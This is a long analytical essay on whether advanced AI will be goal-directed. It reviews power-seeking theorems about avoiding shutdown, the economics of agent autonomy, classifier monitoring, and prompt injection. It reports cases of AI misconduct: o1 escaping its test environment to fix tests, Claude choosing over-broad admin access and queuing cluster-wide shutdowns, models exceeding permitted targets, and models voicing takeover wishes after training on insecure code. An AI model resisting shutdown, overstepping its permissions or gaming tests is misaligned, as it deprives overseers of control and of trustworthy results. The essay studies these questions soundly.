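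Suppose an agent faces two buttons. One switches it off for good. The other lets it into a room with three doors, and it will stay forever behind whichever door it chooses. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four endings. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them, so in the other 18 the optimal policy is to stay on. The endings are symmetric because swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward behind any door gives an equally possible set of rewards.

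Turner and colleagues measure a position's power, roughly, by the average reward an optimal agent could get from there across many possible reward functions. If each ending's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average is 0.5 for shutdown and 0.75 for the room, because from the room the agent can choose the best of three endings.

Real systems are not optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, considered other ways of making decisions, including random choice and choices that depend on learning. The important property is that changing some setting can redirect the agent from one ending to another. If the doors lead to three endings and the off button leads to only one, most settings will keep the agent on.

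These results count possible goals, but they do not show that training picks among them at random. They also assume a system that already has a goal, so they are relevant to what goals would lead to but cannot show that competence requires them.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems fall short even as an argument about danger. The paper separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Thorstad thinks the work of Turner and colleagues comes closer to showing that agents would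 merely keep their options open and avoid shutdown.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume little or nothing about the designers. In an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, a superintelligent agent moves resources between regions of a universe, one of which contains humanity. The agent values each region according to a weight. If the human region has a low weight, the agent moves its resources to other regions. But someone has to set the weights, and if the designers give the human region a high one, the same mathematics implies that the agent will move resources into it.

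Thorstad also objects that the models make agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to weigh reasons against doing so, that the models leave out moral understanding and motivation, and that some of the threats might have easy technical fixes. The objection about designers seems to me the most important for theorems that count goals, but its force depends on how much control designers have over what a system learns to value. Avoiding shutdown would also be a serious problem for a developer who relied on an off switch, even if it led to nothing worse.

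In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts how much it predicts. If one button leads to two endings and another to two different ones, we can't say which offers more power without knowing what the agent wants. But a button that opened every door in the building would appeal to an agent with almost any goal. Tarsney therefore finds the idea most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but is sceptical that the coherence argument can justify this assumption.

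### Long tasks and obstacles

Nate Soares of MIRI makes another argument, which does not depend on axioms or utility functions. He claims that the ability to do long, novel tasks is more or less the same thing as the tendency to act as if one wants things.

No planner can fully observe the world in which a large engineering project takes place, so something will go wrong with almost any plan. A system that switched to a new target after each setback would never finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target, whatever gets in the way. Soares calls this wanting in the behaviourist sense. Nobody thinks an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might reasonably talk about its goals.

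*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, makes a similar case in support of the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. It argues that longer tasks require more initiative, citing measurements by the research organisation METR which show that the length of task AI can complete has grown exponentially. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

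As a claim about behaviour during a task, this is very hard to dispute. Soares admits that it seems almost tautological.

Soares also claims, with less argument, that the target a system learns to pursue may differ from the one its developers intended. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warm beds and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. An AI that had learned the wrong target and was very good at overcoming obstacles might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

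How an agent responds to a cancelled request depends on its target. A booking agent whose target is a ticket to Miami would treat the cancellation as an obstacle, while one whose target is whatever the traveller currently wants would treat it as a new instruction. Both could be equally good at getting round sold-out flights and broken payment pages, so skill at long tasks does not show which target an agent has.

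### Splitting the work into services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed in 2019 that AI could become highly capable without any single system pursuing a broad goal. AI would consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could improve without a single system redesigning itself.

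Building an airport terminal this way might involve one service that forecasts passenger numbers, others that draft designs and estimate costs, and another that looks for faults. Each service delivers its work and stops. People compare the results, choose a design and order the next piece of work.

If the builders hit an underground river halfway through, someone has to notice the problem, decide that the terminal is still worth building, and order new foundations. If people do this, they supply the persistence that Soares describes. If a managing service does it, that service has a goal that lasts until the terminal opens. Soares's argument applies to the whole arrangement and does not determine which part must steer.

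Drexler also noted that a group of rational agents need not form a single agent with one utility function. An airline whose departments work against one another is a familiar example, though it also shows that lacking a common goal can do harm. People can manage a building project that runs into a few surprises a month, but they are too slow to manage the defense of a network against software that changes its methods every second. Drexler's proposal is a good answer to the claim that *all* difficult work needs a goal-directed AI, but it is weaker where surprises come faster than people can respond. Developers also have economic reasons to automate the management.

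### What a general agent must know

One result shows that general competence requires knowledge, though not that it requires goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts how its environment responds to actions. This holds however the developer built or trained the agent.

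The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that an action sometimes fails, and we want to know how often it works. We ask the agent to try it 100 times and to commit at the start to getting either at most *k* successes or more than *k*. We repeat the question for different values of *k*. If the agent chooses "more than *k*" for every value up to 69 and switches at 70, it behaves as if the action works about 70% of the time. A competent agent has to switch near the right value, so we can infer the probability from its choices even if it has never stated one. We can recover the whole model by asking such questions about every action in every situation.

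Richens and colleagues also bounded the error. Let P be the true probability, n the largest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and δ its maximum failure rate relative to an optimal agent. The estimate is then wrong by at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. Agents that can handle longer sequences must have more accurate models. An agent that optimises only the immediate result of its next action does not need a model.

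They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. The theorem covers only small, idealised worlds that the agent can observe fully and whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything, though the randomness makes the recovered model less accurate.

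The theorem treats the goal as an input that someone supplies and the agent acts on, so it does not prove that capable AI must have goals. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour contains a world model, but say explicitly that they do not prove how the agent uses it, for instance whether it plans. The result may help people who want AI without goals, because a predictive model taken from an agent could answer questions without acting. The same model could also help an agent pursue any well-defined objective, good or bad.

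### Task goals and standing goals

A system that finishes long, unfamiliar jobs by itself must pursue a goal while it works, so Soares is right about task goals. The only way to avoid them is to divide up the job and have people direct the work.

Standing goals do not follow in the same way. A booking agent might serve three travellers in one day. The first pays $5 to move from the airport hotel to the downtown one, the second pays to move from downtown to the beach, and the third pays to move from the beach to the airport. The agent has made the same three swaps as the program in the money pump, but nobody is worse off, because each traveller got the hotel they preferred. An agent can be consistent within each task and still take on new preferences with the next user.

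An argument that advanced AI will have standing goals therefore needs a further premise about what developers want or what training produces. For example, a company might want its agents to behave consistently across thousands of tasks, or training on many tasks might give a system an aim that helped with all of them.

As with always-on agents, the difference between having a task and having a standing goal matters less when the task is very long. An agent told to run a business for ten years has much the same reasons to stay switched on and gather resources as one with a standing goal. The owner can withdraw the request, but this helps only if the agent treats the withdrawal as the end of the task.

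## Why developers build agents, and what could restrain them

Someone or something has to keep a long task on course, but a person could do it. Whether developers leave the job to people depends largely on how much they would lose by doing so. Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people who keep AI as a tool will lose out to those who build agents, for two reasons. Agents are worth more because nobody has to approve each step, and they become more capable because they can choose what to compute, look up and try.

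### The cost of approval

Suppose an agent needs 200 steps of 10 seconds each to finish a task. The task takes 33 minutes if the agent works alone, and almost four hours if a person spends one minute checking each step. If next year's model needs only one second per step, the unchecked task takes just over three minutes, but the checked task still takes about three hours and 23 minutes. Making the agent ten times faster therefore shortens the checked task by only 13%.

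Computer engineers know this effect as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. In the example *p* is one seventh, so even an infinitely fast agent would speed up the supervised task by a factor of only 1.17. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a human accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can never make the firm more than twice as fast. The relative cost of human approval therefore rises as AI improves, and a firm may eventually prefer an unsupervised agent even if it is worse in other respects.

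Human checks can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mainly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided who won, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern adds that people mostly want results rather than advice. Drivers use Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, because they want to reach their destination, and many would rather not drive at all.

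The arithmetic assumes that a person checks every step. Approving a plan at the start and inspecting the result at the end might take ten minutes altogether, and the task would then take 43 minutes. The argument is therefore much stronger against step-by-step approval than against having people make a few important decisions.

### Choosing what to compute, look up and try

Gwern's second argument is that agency makes a system better at learning, even if people only want answers from it. Suppose a chemist wants to know, to within one degree, at what temperature between 0 and 1,000°C a compound breaks down. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs on the order of a thousand of them. A system that chooses its own tests can start at 500°C, go to 250°C or 750°C depending on the result, and keep halving the range. It needs only ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In simple problems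 like this one, reducing the error to ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples but only log(1/ε) chosen ones.

Choice matters even more when success is rare. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a record of its movements would contain almost no successes to learn from, but an arm that can try its best guess, see the result and try again will improve. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which exposed it to positions that were not in its data from human games.

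Gwern finds similar choices at every level of machine learning, including which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on and how to design the next network. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always answer instead of acting, so the best agent must match the best tool if it has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

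This argument treats choices that stay inside the computer, such as rereading part of a document, the same as choices that affect the outside world, such as ordering a chemical or emailing a supplier. A developer can get many of the gains from internal choices while building a system that only produces answers. The proof also compares the best possible systems and ignores the difficulty of controlling them. Still, a system that learns by trial and error needs an environment to act in. Reinforcement learning has driven recent gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Gwern was right that developers would go beyond training models on other people's examples.

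### Shah's reasons

Rohin Shah's economic argument is that people have goals and build AI to help achieve them, so a person and an AI working together will pursue goals, though the AI by itself need not. But if the AI is much more intelligent than the person, delegating most or all decisions to it will usually be efficient.

Shah also described a compromise in which a person decides each day what the agent should do, and the agent plans only to the end of that day. Shah did not think this was safe, because very powerful planning over a single day could still do a great deal of harm. But it would keep much of the AI's economic value while avoiding long-term goals.

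Another reason to build goal-directed systems is that they can find methods people would not have thought of. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that commentators took for a mistake, and went on to win the game. A system that searches for whatever wins can find moves like this that a system imitating human players probably wouldn't.

Shah also considered RL a likely route to superhuman performance, and its mathematics describes an agent that maximises its total future reward. However, developers usually train in episodes with a beginning and an end, so Shah expected any resulting goals to extend only to the end of the episode. Training an AI chief executive this way would mean running companies many times to see which decisions worked. A reader objected that a model that learns to pursue something during an episode might not learn to stop caring about it afterwards.

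Shah gave less weight to two other arguments. The first is that humans and perhaps other animals, the only generally intelligent agents we know of, have goals. But evolution produced all of them, and developers may use other methods. The second is that a goal can make a system easier to predict. Few people can predict Magnus Carlsen's next chess move, but almost anyone can predict that he will beat an amateur. Shah thought predictability was a strange reason to build a system with goals if the predictable outcome is a catastrophe.

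Readers suggested that the need for trust could be a motive to build AI with standing goals. Groups that distrust one another might cooperate by building an agent with values they could all verify. People might also trust an AI with explicit values more than a system that a distant stranger controls.

### Agents on the market

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the economic prediction. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, became generally available in May 2025. Anthropic announced that Claude Code's annualised revenue had reached $1 billion by November 2025 and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. *If Anyone Builds It* attributes the laboratories' interest in agents to user demand and investor enthusiasm.

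*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents. Developers had released 24 of them, or given them major new agentic features, in 2024 or 2025. The index grades autonomy from level 1, where the user operates the system, to level 5, where the user only observes it. Chat agents were at levels 1 to 3. Agents that control a web browser were at levels 4 and 5, and users had little opportunity to intervene during a task. Business agents were at levels 1 and 2 while customers were designing them, but at levels 3 to 5 once in use. Developers published far more about what their products could do than about their safety.

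### How long a task agents can complete

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its staff time human experts on a set of tasks, run each agent several times on the same tasks, and fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty. An agent with an eight-hour horizon does not necessarily work for eight hours, and it usually finishes much faster than a person would.

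At the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

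METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

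The trend is more certain than the individual estimates. Long tasks are expensive to time, and when METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that lengthening the horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 are almost equally difficult for AI, so lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours.

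A larger doubt is whether the results carry over to ordinary work. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and an outcome that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

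Both findings are compatible with a strong market for agents. They suggest that agents replace human direction first in tasks where success is easy to check, and that people keep more of the decisions in other tasks.

### Plans for automated research

AI laboratories also want agents for their own research. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes an OpenAI researcher who said in July 2025 that the team was working hard to automate its own job. By then, the company's latest agent had helped train a better version of itself. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a goal of having an intern-level automated research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

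Agents already speed up parts of this work. In a METR pilot, people used AI to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Newsroom America reported that a heavily redacted METR study suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

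Models are weaker at research judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier. Choosing what to investigate is hard to train because the result may take months to appear and people may not agree on whether it was a success. For now, people set the direction of research while agents carry out much of it, which resembles Shah's compromise except that the agents work for longer at a time. A laboratory that also automated the choice of direction would be asking its agents to pursue something closer to a standing goal.

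### How much autonomy users grant

The figures on how much autonomy agents have in practice come mainly from Anthropic, which sells agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions up to early 2026. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had largely stopped approving actions in advance, and instead watched the agent and stepped in.

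The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady across model releases, which suggests that users had not been giving the existing models all the autonomy they could handle.

People were less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, they were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, 67% for complex ones, and 73% overall. These figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

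Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that on most plans an automated classifier would review actions instead, blocking those that looked irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. In October the company said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions. This makes it easier to run agents overnight, when few engineers would stay up to approve each action. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found that it had worked until 5 a.m. and prepared three sets of code changes.

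Anthropic made the change mainly because users had come to approve requests for permission out of habit, accepting 97% of them. To find out what users might be missing, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

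The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer who could lose a real database. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. Even so, the decline over a session is a serious problem for anyone who relies on step-by-step approval, and it gets worse as tasks get longer.

### Errors, liability and attackers

Gwern expected agents to be adopted more slowly because of regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together. Small errors also matter because they accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake will succeed at a 200-step task only 13% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. Good agents correct many of their mistakes, but some mistakes cannot be undone. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital about $440 million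 in 45 minutes, before its staff could work out what was wrong.

Anthropic's classifier has stopped some expensive mistakes inside the company. In one session, Claude tried to shut down programs on about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In another, someone asked Claude to set up read access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control.

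A company that uses AI usually remains responsible for the results. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. That chatbot had only answered a question, and an agent that can also issue tickets and refunds exposes its operator to larger claims.

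Agents that read web pages and messages are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in what the agent reads. A company that Anthropic hired made 720 such attempts against three Claude models with the classifier on, and none succeeded. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour, but he wanted more independent confirmation. He pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the main study. It might also miss a malicious software package that looked like a normal part of running a test, so he would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

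Some users still review Claude's actions for certain kinds of work. The Nuro engineer checks Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health does not let Claude send messages to other people without permission. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll company, checks every action when working on live systems. Anthropic also recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

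A rough calculation helps explain this pattern. Suppose that an engineer's time costs $60 an hour, one in twenty 200-step tasks includes a dangerous command, and the engineer catches 13.6% of these commands. Approving every step, at one minute each, costs $200 per task and prevents an accident in about one task in 147, or about $29,000 per accident prevented. That is far too much to spend protecting a draft on a laptop, but it may be cheap for a customer database.

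For routine work, then, fear of errors has not pushed users back towards tools. It has created a market for software that supervises agents.

### What the market rewards

Customers pay for agents to complete assigned tasks and generally dislike agents doing more than they asked. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra partly on this basis. It tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, and Astra never did. Anthropic's classifier likewise checks whether an action fits what the user wanted. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that customers don't want an agent that pursues its own projects.

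The commercial evidence therefore supports task goals much more than standing goals. It does not rule out standing goals, because customers can penalise only what they notice.

Sellers may also want something that users did not ask for. Gwern gives the example of YouTube, which replaced a tool that predicted the next video a person would watch with an RL agent that chooses recommendations for their effect. A travel company could similarly build an agent that steers every customer towards hotels that pay a commission. That agent would have a narrow but standing goal with a clear commercial purpose.

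Very long assignments are the other exception. A firm that wants an agent to manage its supply chain for years needs the agent to keep pursuing a goal, and may not care whether that goal comes from the firm's instructions or from training. Such assignments depend on skills that are hard to check and hard to train, so agents currently do less of this work than they do programming.

### Proposals to limit agency

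Some people want to restrict agents regardless of what the market rewards. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued that the risk to people grows as they give up more control. They arranged systems on a scale, starting with those in which a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue. They think nobody should build systems at the top level, where the model writes and runs new code without fixed limits. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers indicated a massive Soviet missile attack and people prevented a disaster by checking the warning against other systems.

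Coding agents on sale in 2026 already write and run new code, so whether the proposal covers them depends on how tightly their environment confines them. The proposal also relies on effective human control. The tests of step-by-step approval are discouraging, but users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Although a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, people seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones, so a requirement for human control could ask them to approve only the large ones.

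Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposed a different line in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He interprets AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a system that predicts the shapes of proteins may be highly intelligent without acting at all. Aguirre would allow systems with one or two of these properties, under rules that become stricter as they gain more. He would ban building systems strong in all three until people know how to control them.

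This preserves most of what people want from tools, but gives up the product Gwern predicts buyers will want most, an intelligent general assistant that does the work itself. A developer who stopped at two properties would need some assurance that competitors would stop too. Aguirre therefore wants governments to impose the limits and coordinate them internationally.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, so regulators could act before a system became superintelligent. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. Casar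 has since said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

A version of Reason's objection applies to any list of traits. Autonomy and planning come in degrees, so a definition broad enough to cover the first dangerous system may also cover an assistant that books flights. Narrowing the definition encourages developers to build systems that fall just outside it.

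### Why a scaffold makes the line hard to enforce

Even a clear legal definition of an agent would be hard to apply, because adding a scaffold turns a model that only answers questions into an agent. Its basic loop takes a few dozen lines of code. A law that allowed the model but banned the loop would have to be enforced against everyone able to write those lines, including people who have downloaded a model to their own computers.

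The company that supplies the model may not know how customers are using it. Anthropic says it can't reliably tell which requests from an outside developer belong to the same agent session. An agent that looks autonomous to Anthropic may also have a human reviewing its work out of the company's view.

People who favour limits can reply that the loop adds much less than it seems to. In 2023 hobbyists put GPT-4 in such a loop with a program called Auto-GPT, and it often repeated itself or strayed from the task. Agents became reliable largely because developers trained models to use tools and complete long tasks. That training takes place at a small number of companies, which a regulator can inspect, so a rule could cover the training instead of the loop. But much of this training, such as that on mathematics and programming, also improves models that only answer questions, so developers have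 a legitimate reason to do it anyway.

Aguirre proposed regulating computing power, which is easier to measure than autonomy, by limiting training to 10²⁷ operations and running a system to 10²⁰ operations per second. Very few manufacturers make the most advanced chips, so governments could track the chips and eventually build limits into the hardware. The limits would apply whether or not anyone adds a scaffold. But they would restrict large tools as well as large agents, and as methods improve, developers will be able to build more capable agents within them.

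Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Companies with money to lose would then have a reason to keep their systems narrow or passive, or to control who adds a scaffold to them. Liability would have little effect on an anonymous user with a downloaded model, which is one reason Aguirre combines it with limits on computing power.

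Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action an agent takes, because it thinks they would cause delay without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather have regulators ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic's own data support its objection to step-by-step approval, but the standard it prefers would also be hard to meet when an agent works from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. while its user is asleep, unless software did the monitoring.

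## What a model picks up from predicting human text

Developers can decide how much autonomy an agent gets, but they have less control over what the model inside it learned before anyone gave it a task. Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts text, but this can still lead to goal-directed behaviour, because most of the text was written by people, who have goals.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after pretraining alone. In a short story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this, a model has to keep track of what David wants, what Linda doesn't know, and how a weak reference would affect her chances.

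### One prompt, two voices

Suppose a model is continuing a story in which Dana is haggling with Luis, the manager of a Miami hotel, over its last sea-view room. Dana has promised herself to pay no more than $200 a night, and Luis will lose his bonus if he lets the room go for less than $260. If the next words are "Dana leaned on the counter and said", a good model will probably have her mention a cheaper hotel across the street. If they are "Luis checked his screen and said", it will probably have him mention another guest who asked about the room. Each line fits the speaker's goal, and the two goals conflict.

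The model must represent both characters' goals, but it doesn't need to have either, and pretraining penalises it for taking sides. If the network favoured cheap rooms, it would make Luis give in too easily, and training would correct this. For example, if Luis holds out in the original story, a model that gave this a probability of 0.6 has an error of −ln 0.6, or about 0.5, while one that gave it 0.05 has an error of about 3.0.

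The distinction between a model's goals and a character's matters less once the text has effects. If a scaffold sends Dana's lines to a real hotel, the hotel has to deal with a determined bargainer, even if only the character has the goal. But the bargaining lasts only as long as the model keeps writing as Dana.

### The simulators idea

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, a writer using the name Janus developed this point into a general account of language models in the essay *Simulators*. *Janus Simulators*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that researchers had spent the 2010s arguing about whether agents, genies or oracles would be safest. Janus argued that GPT models were none of these.

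Janus compared the network to the laws of physics, and the characters it simulates to things that obey those laws. Physics applies equally to both players in a chess match. Similarly, a predictor can simulate characters with any goal, and with any level of skill up to its own limit. It can write a villain's defeat or his victory, depending on the story. Pretraining also gives the network no direct incentive to influence the text it receives next, because that text comes from a fixed collection.

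Prediction may not be completely isolated from its effects over a series of training runs. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* describes a hypothetical model that finds an especially good way to explain a formula. Many users learn the explanation, and some repeat it in papers and blogs. The next model trains on those pages, which reinforces whatever computation produced the explanation. Training could thus favour computations that change what people write, although nobody rewarded them for it. This is still a long way from a model with a plan to influence the world.

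### Planning a rhyme

There is evidence that a language model can plan ahead, even though it writes one word at a time. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested this by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asking for a rhyming couplet. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that each correspond roughly to a concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

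When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit". The planned word had therefore influenced the words that led up to it. The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

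Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of lines that rhymed with, say, "pain", and subtracted the average for lines that rhymed with "sick". Adding the difference to the activations at a single word at the end of a new first line usually changed the rhyme of the second. To check that the whole second line led up to the rhyme, they removed the first line and the second line's final word, then had the model fill in that word again. It chose the planned rhyme more often than chance. A similar change at the end of a question affected whether the model wrote "a" or "an" before the answer. Models with only pretraining also planned, though less strongly than those with later training.

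Models differ in where they store a planned rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information there. Maar and colleagues likewise found that changing activations at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two sizes of Gemma, while changing them at the word before the line break worked in every model.

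These results show that a next-word predictor can look ahead, but they are weak evidence of a lasting goal. The plan comes from the prompt and covers about ten words. The models also showed no sign of resisting a change to it. When researchers substituted another rhyme, most wrote towards the new one about as well as they had towards the old one.

### How later training selects a character

The simulators idea does not explain why an assistant such as Claude seems to be much the same character in every conversation. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, offer an explanation they call the persona selection model. They credit Janus and several other writers with the underlying ideas.

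A model picks up personas during pretraining, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who is formal at work and casual with friends still has one persona, because the person and the situation together predict the behaviour. A model that can infer the persona behind a passage can better predict the rest of it.

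A model with only pretraining can already serve as a crude assistant if the prompt is a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant. At that point the Assistant could be almost anyone. Later training, through fine-tuning and RL, narrows the possibilities. Marks and colleagues describe each training example as evidence about the character:

P(persona | example) ∝ P(persona) × P(example | persona).

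Suppose that a model initially assigns a 95% probability to the Assistant being a competent and honest programmer, 4.9% to it being careless and 0.1% to it being malicious. Training then rewards the Assistant for inserting a security hole into a few lines of code without being asked. Suppose also that an honest programmer would do this one time in 1,000, a careless one one time in ten and a malicious one half the time. After one example, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to about 8%, and the probability that it is careless rises to 77%. After three examples, the probability that it is malicious is 72%.

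Real training is messier than this, but researchers have seen a similar effect. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes said they wanted to harm people or take over the world. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short summary of the idea, describes a remedy. When researchers explicitly asked for cheating during training, the model learned to cheat on coding tasks without becoming malicious elsewhere. In the formula, an honest programmer and a malicious one are about equally likely to do what the user asked, so the example provides no evidence of malice.

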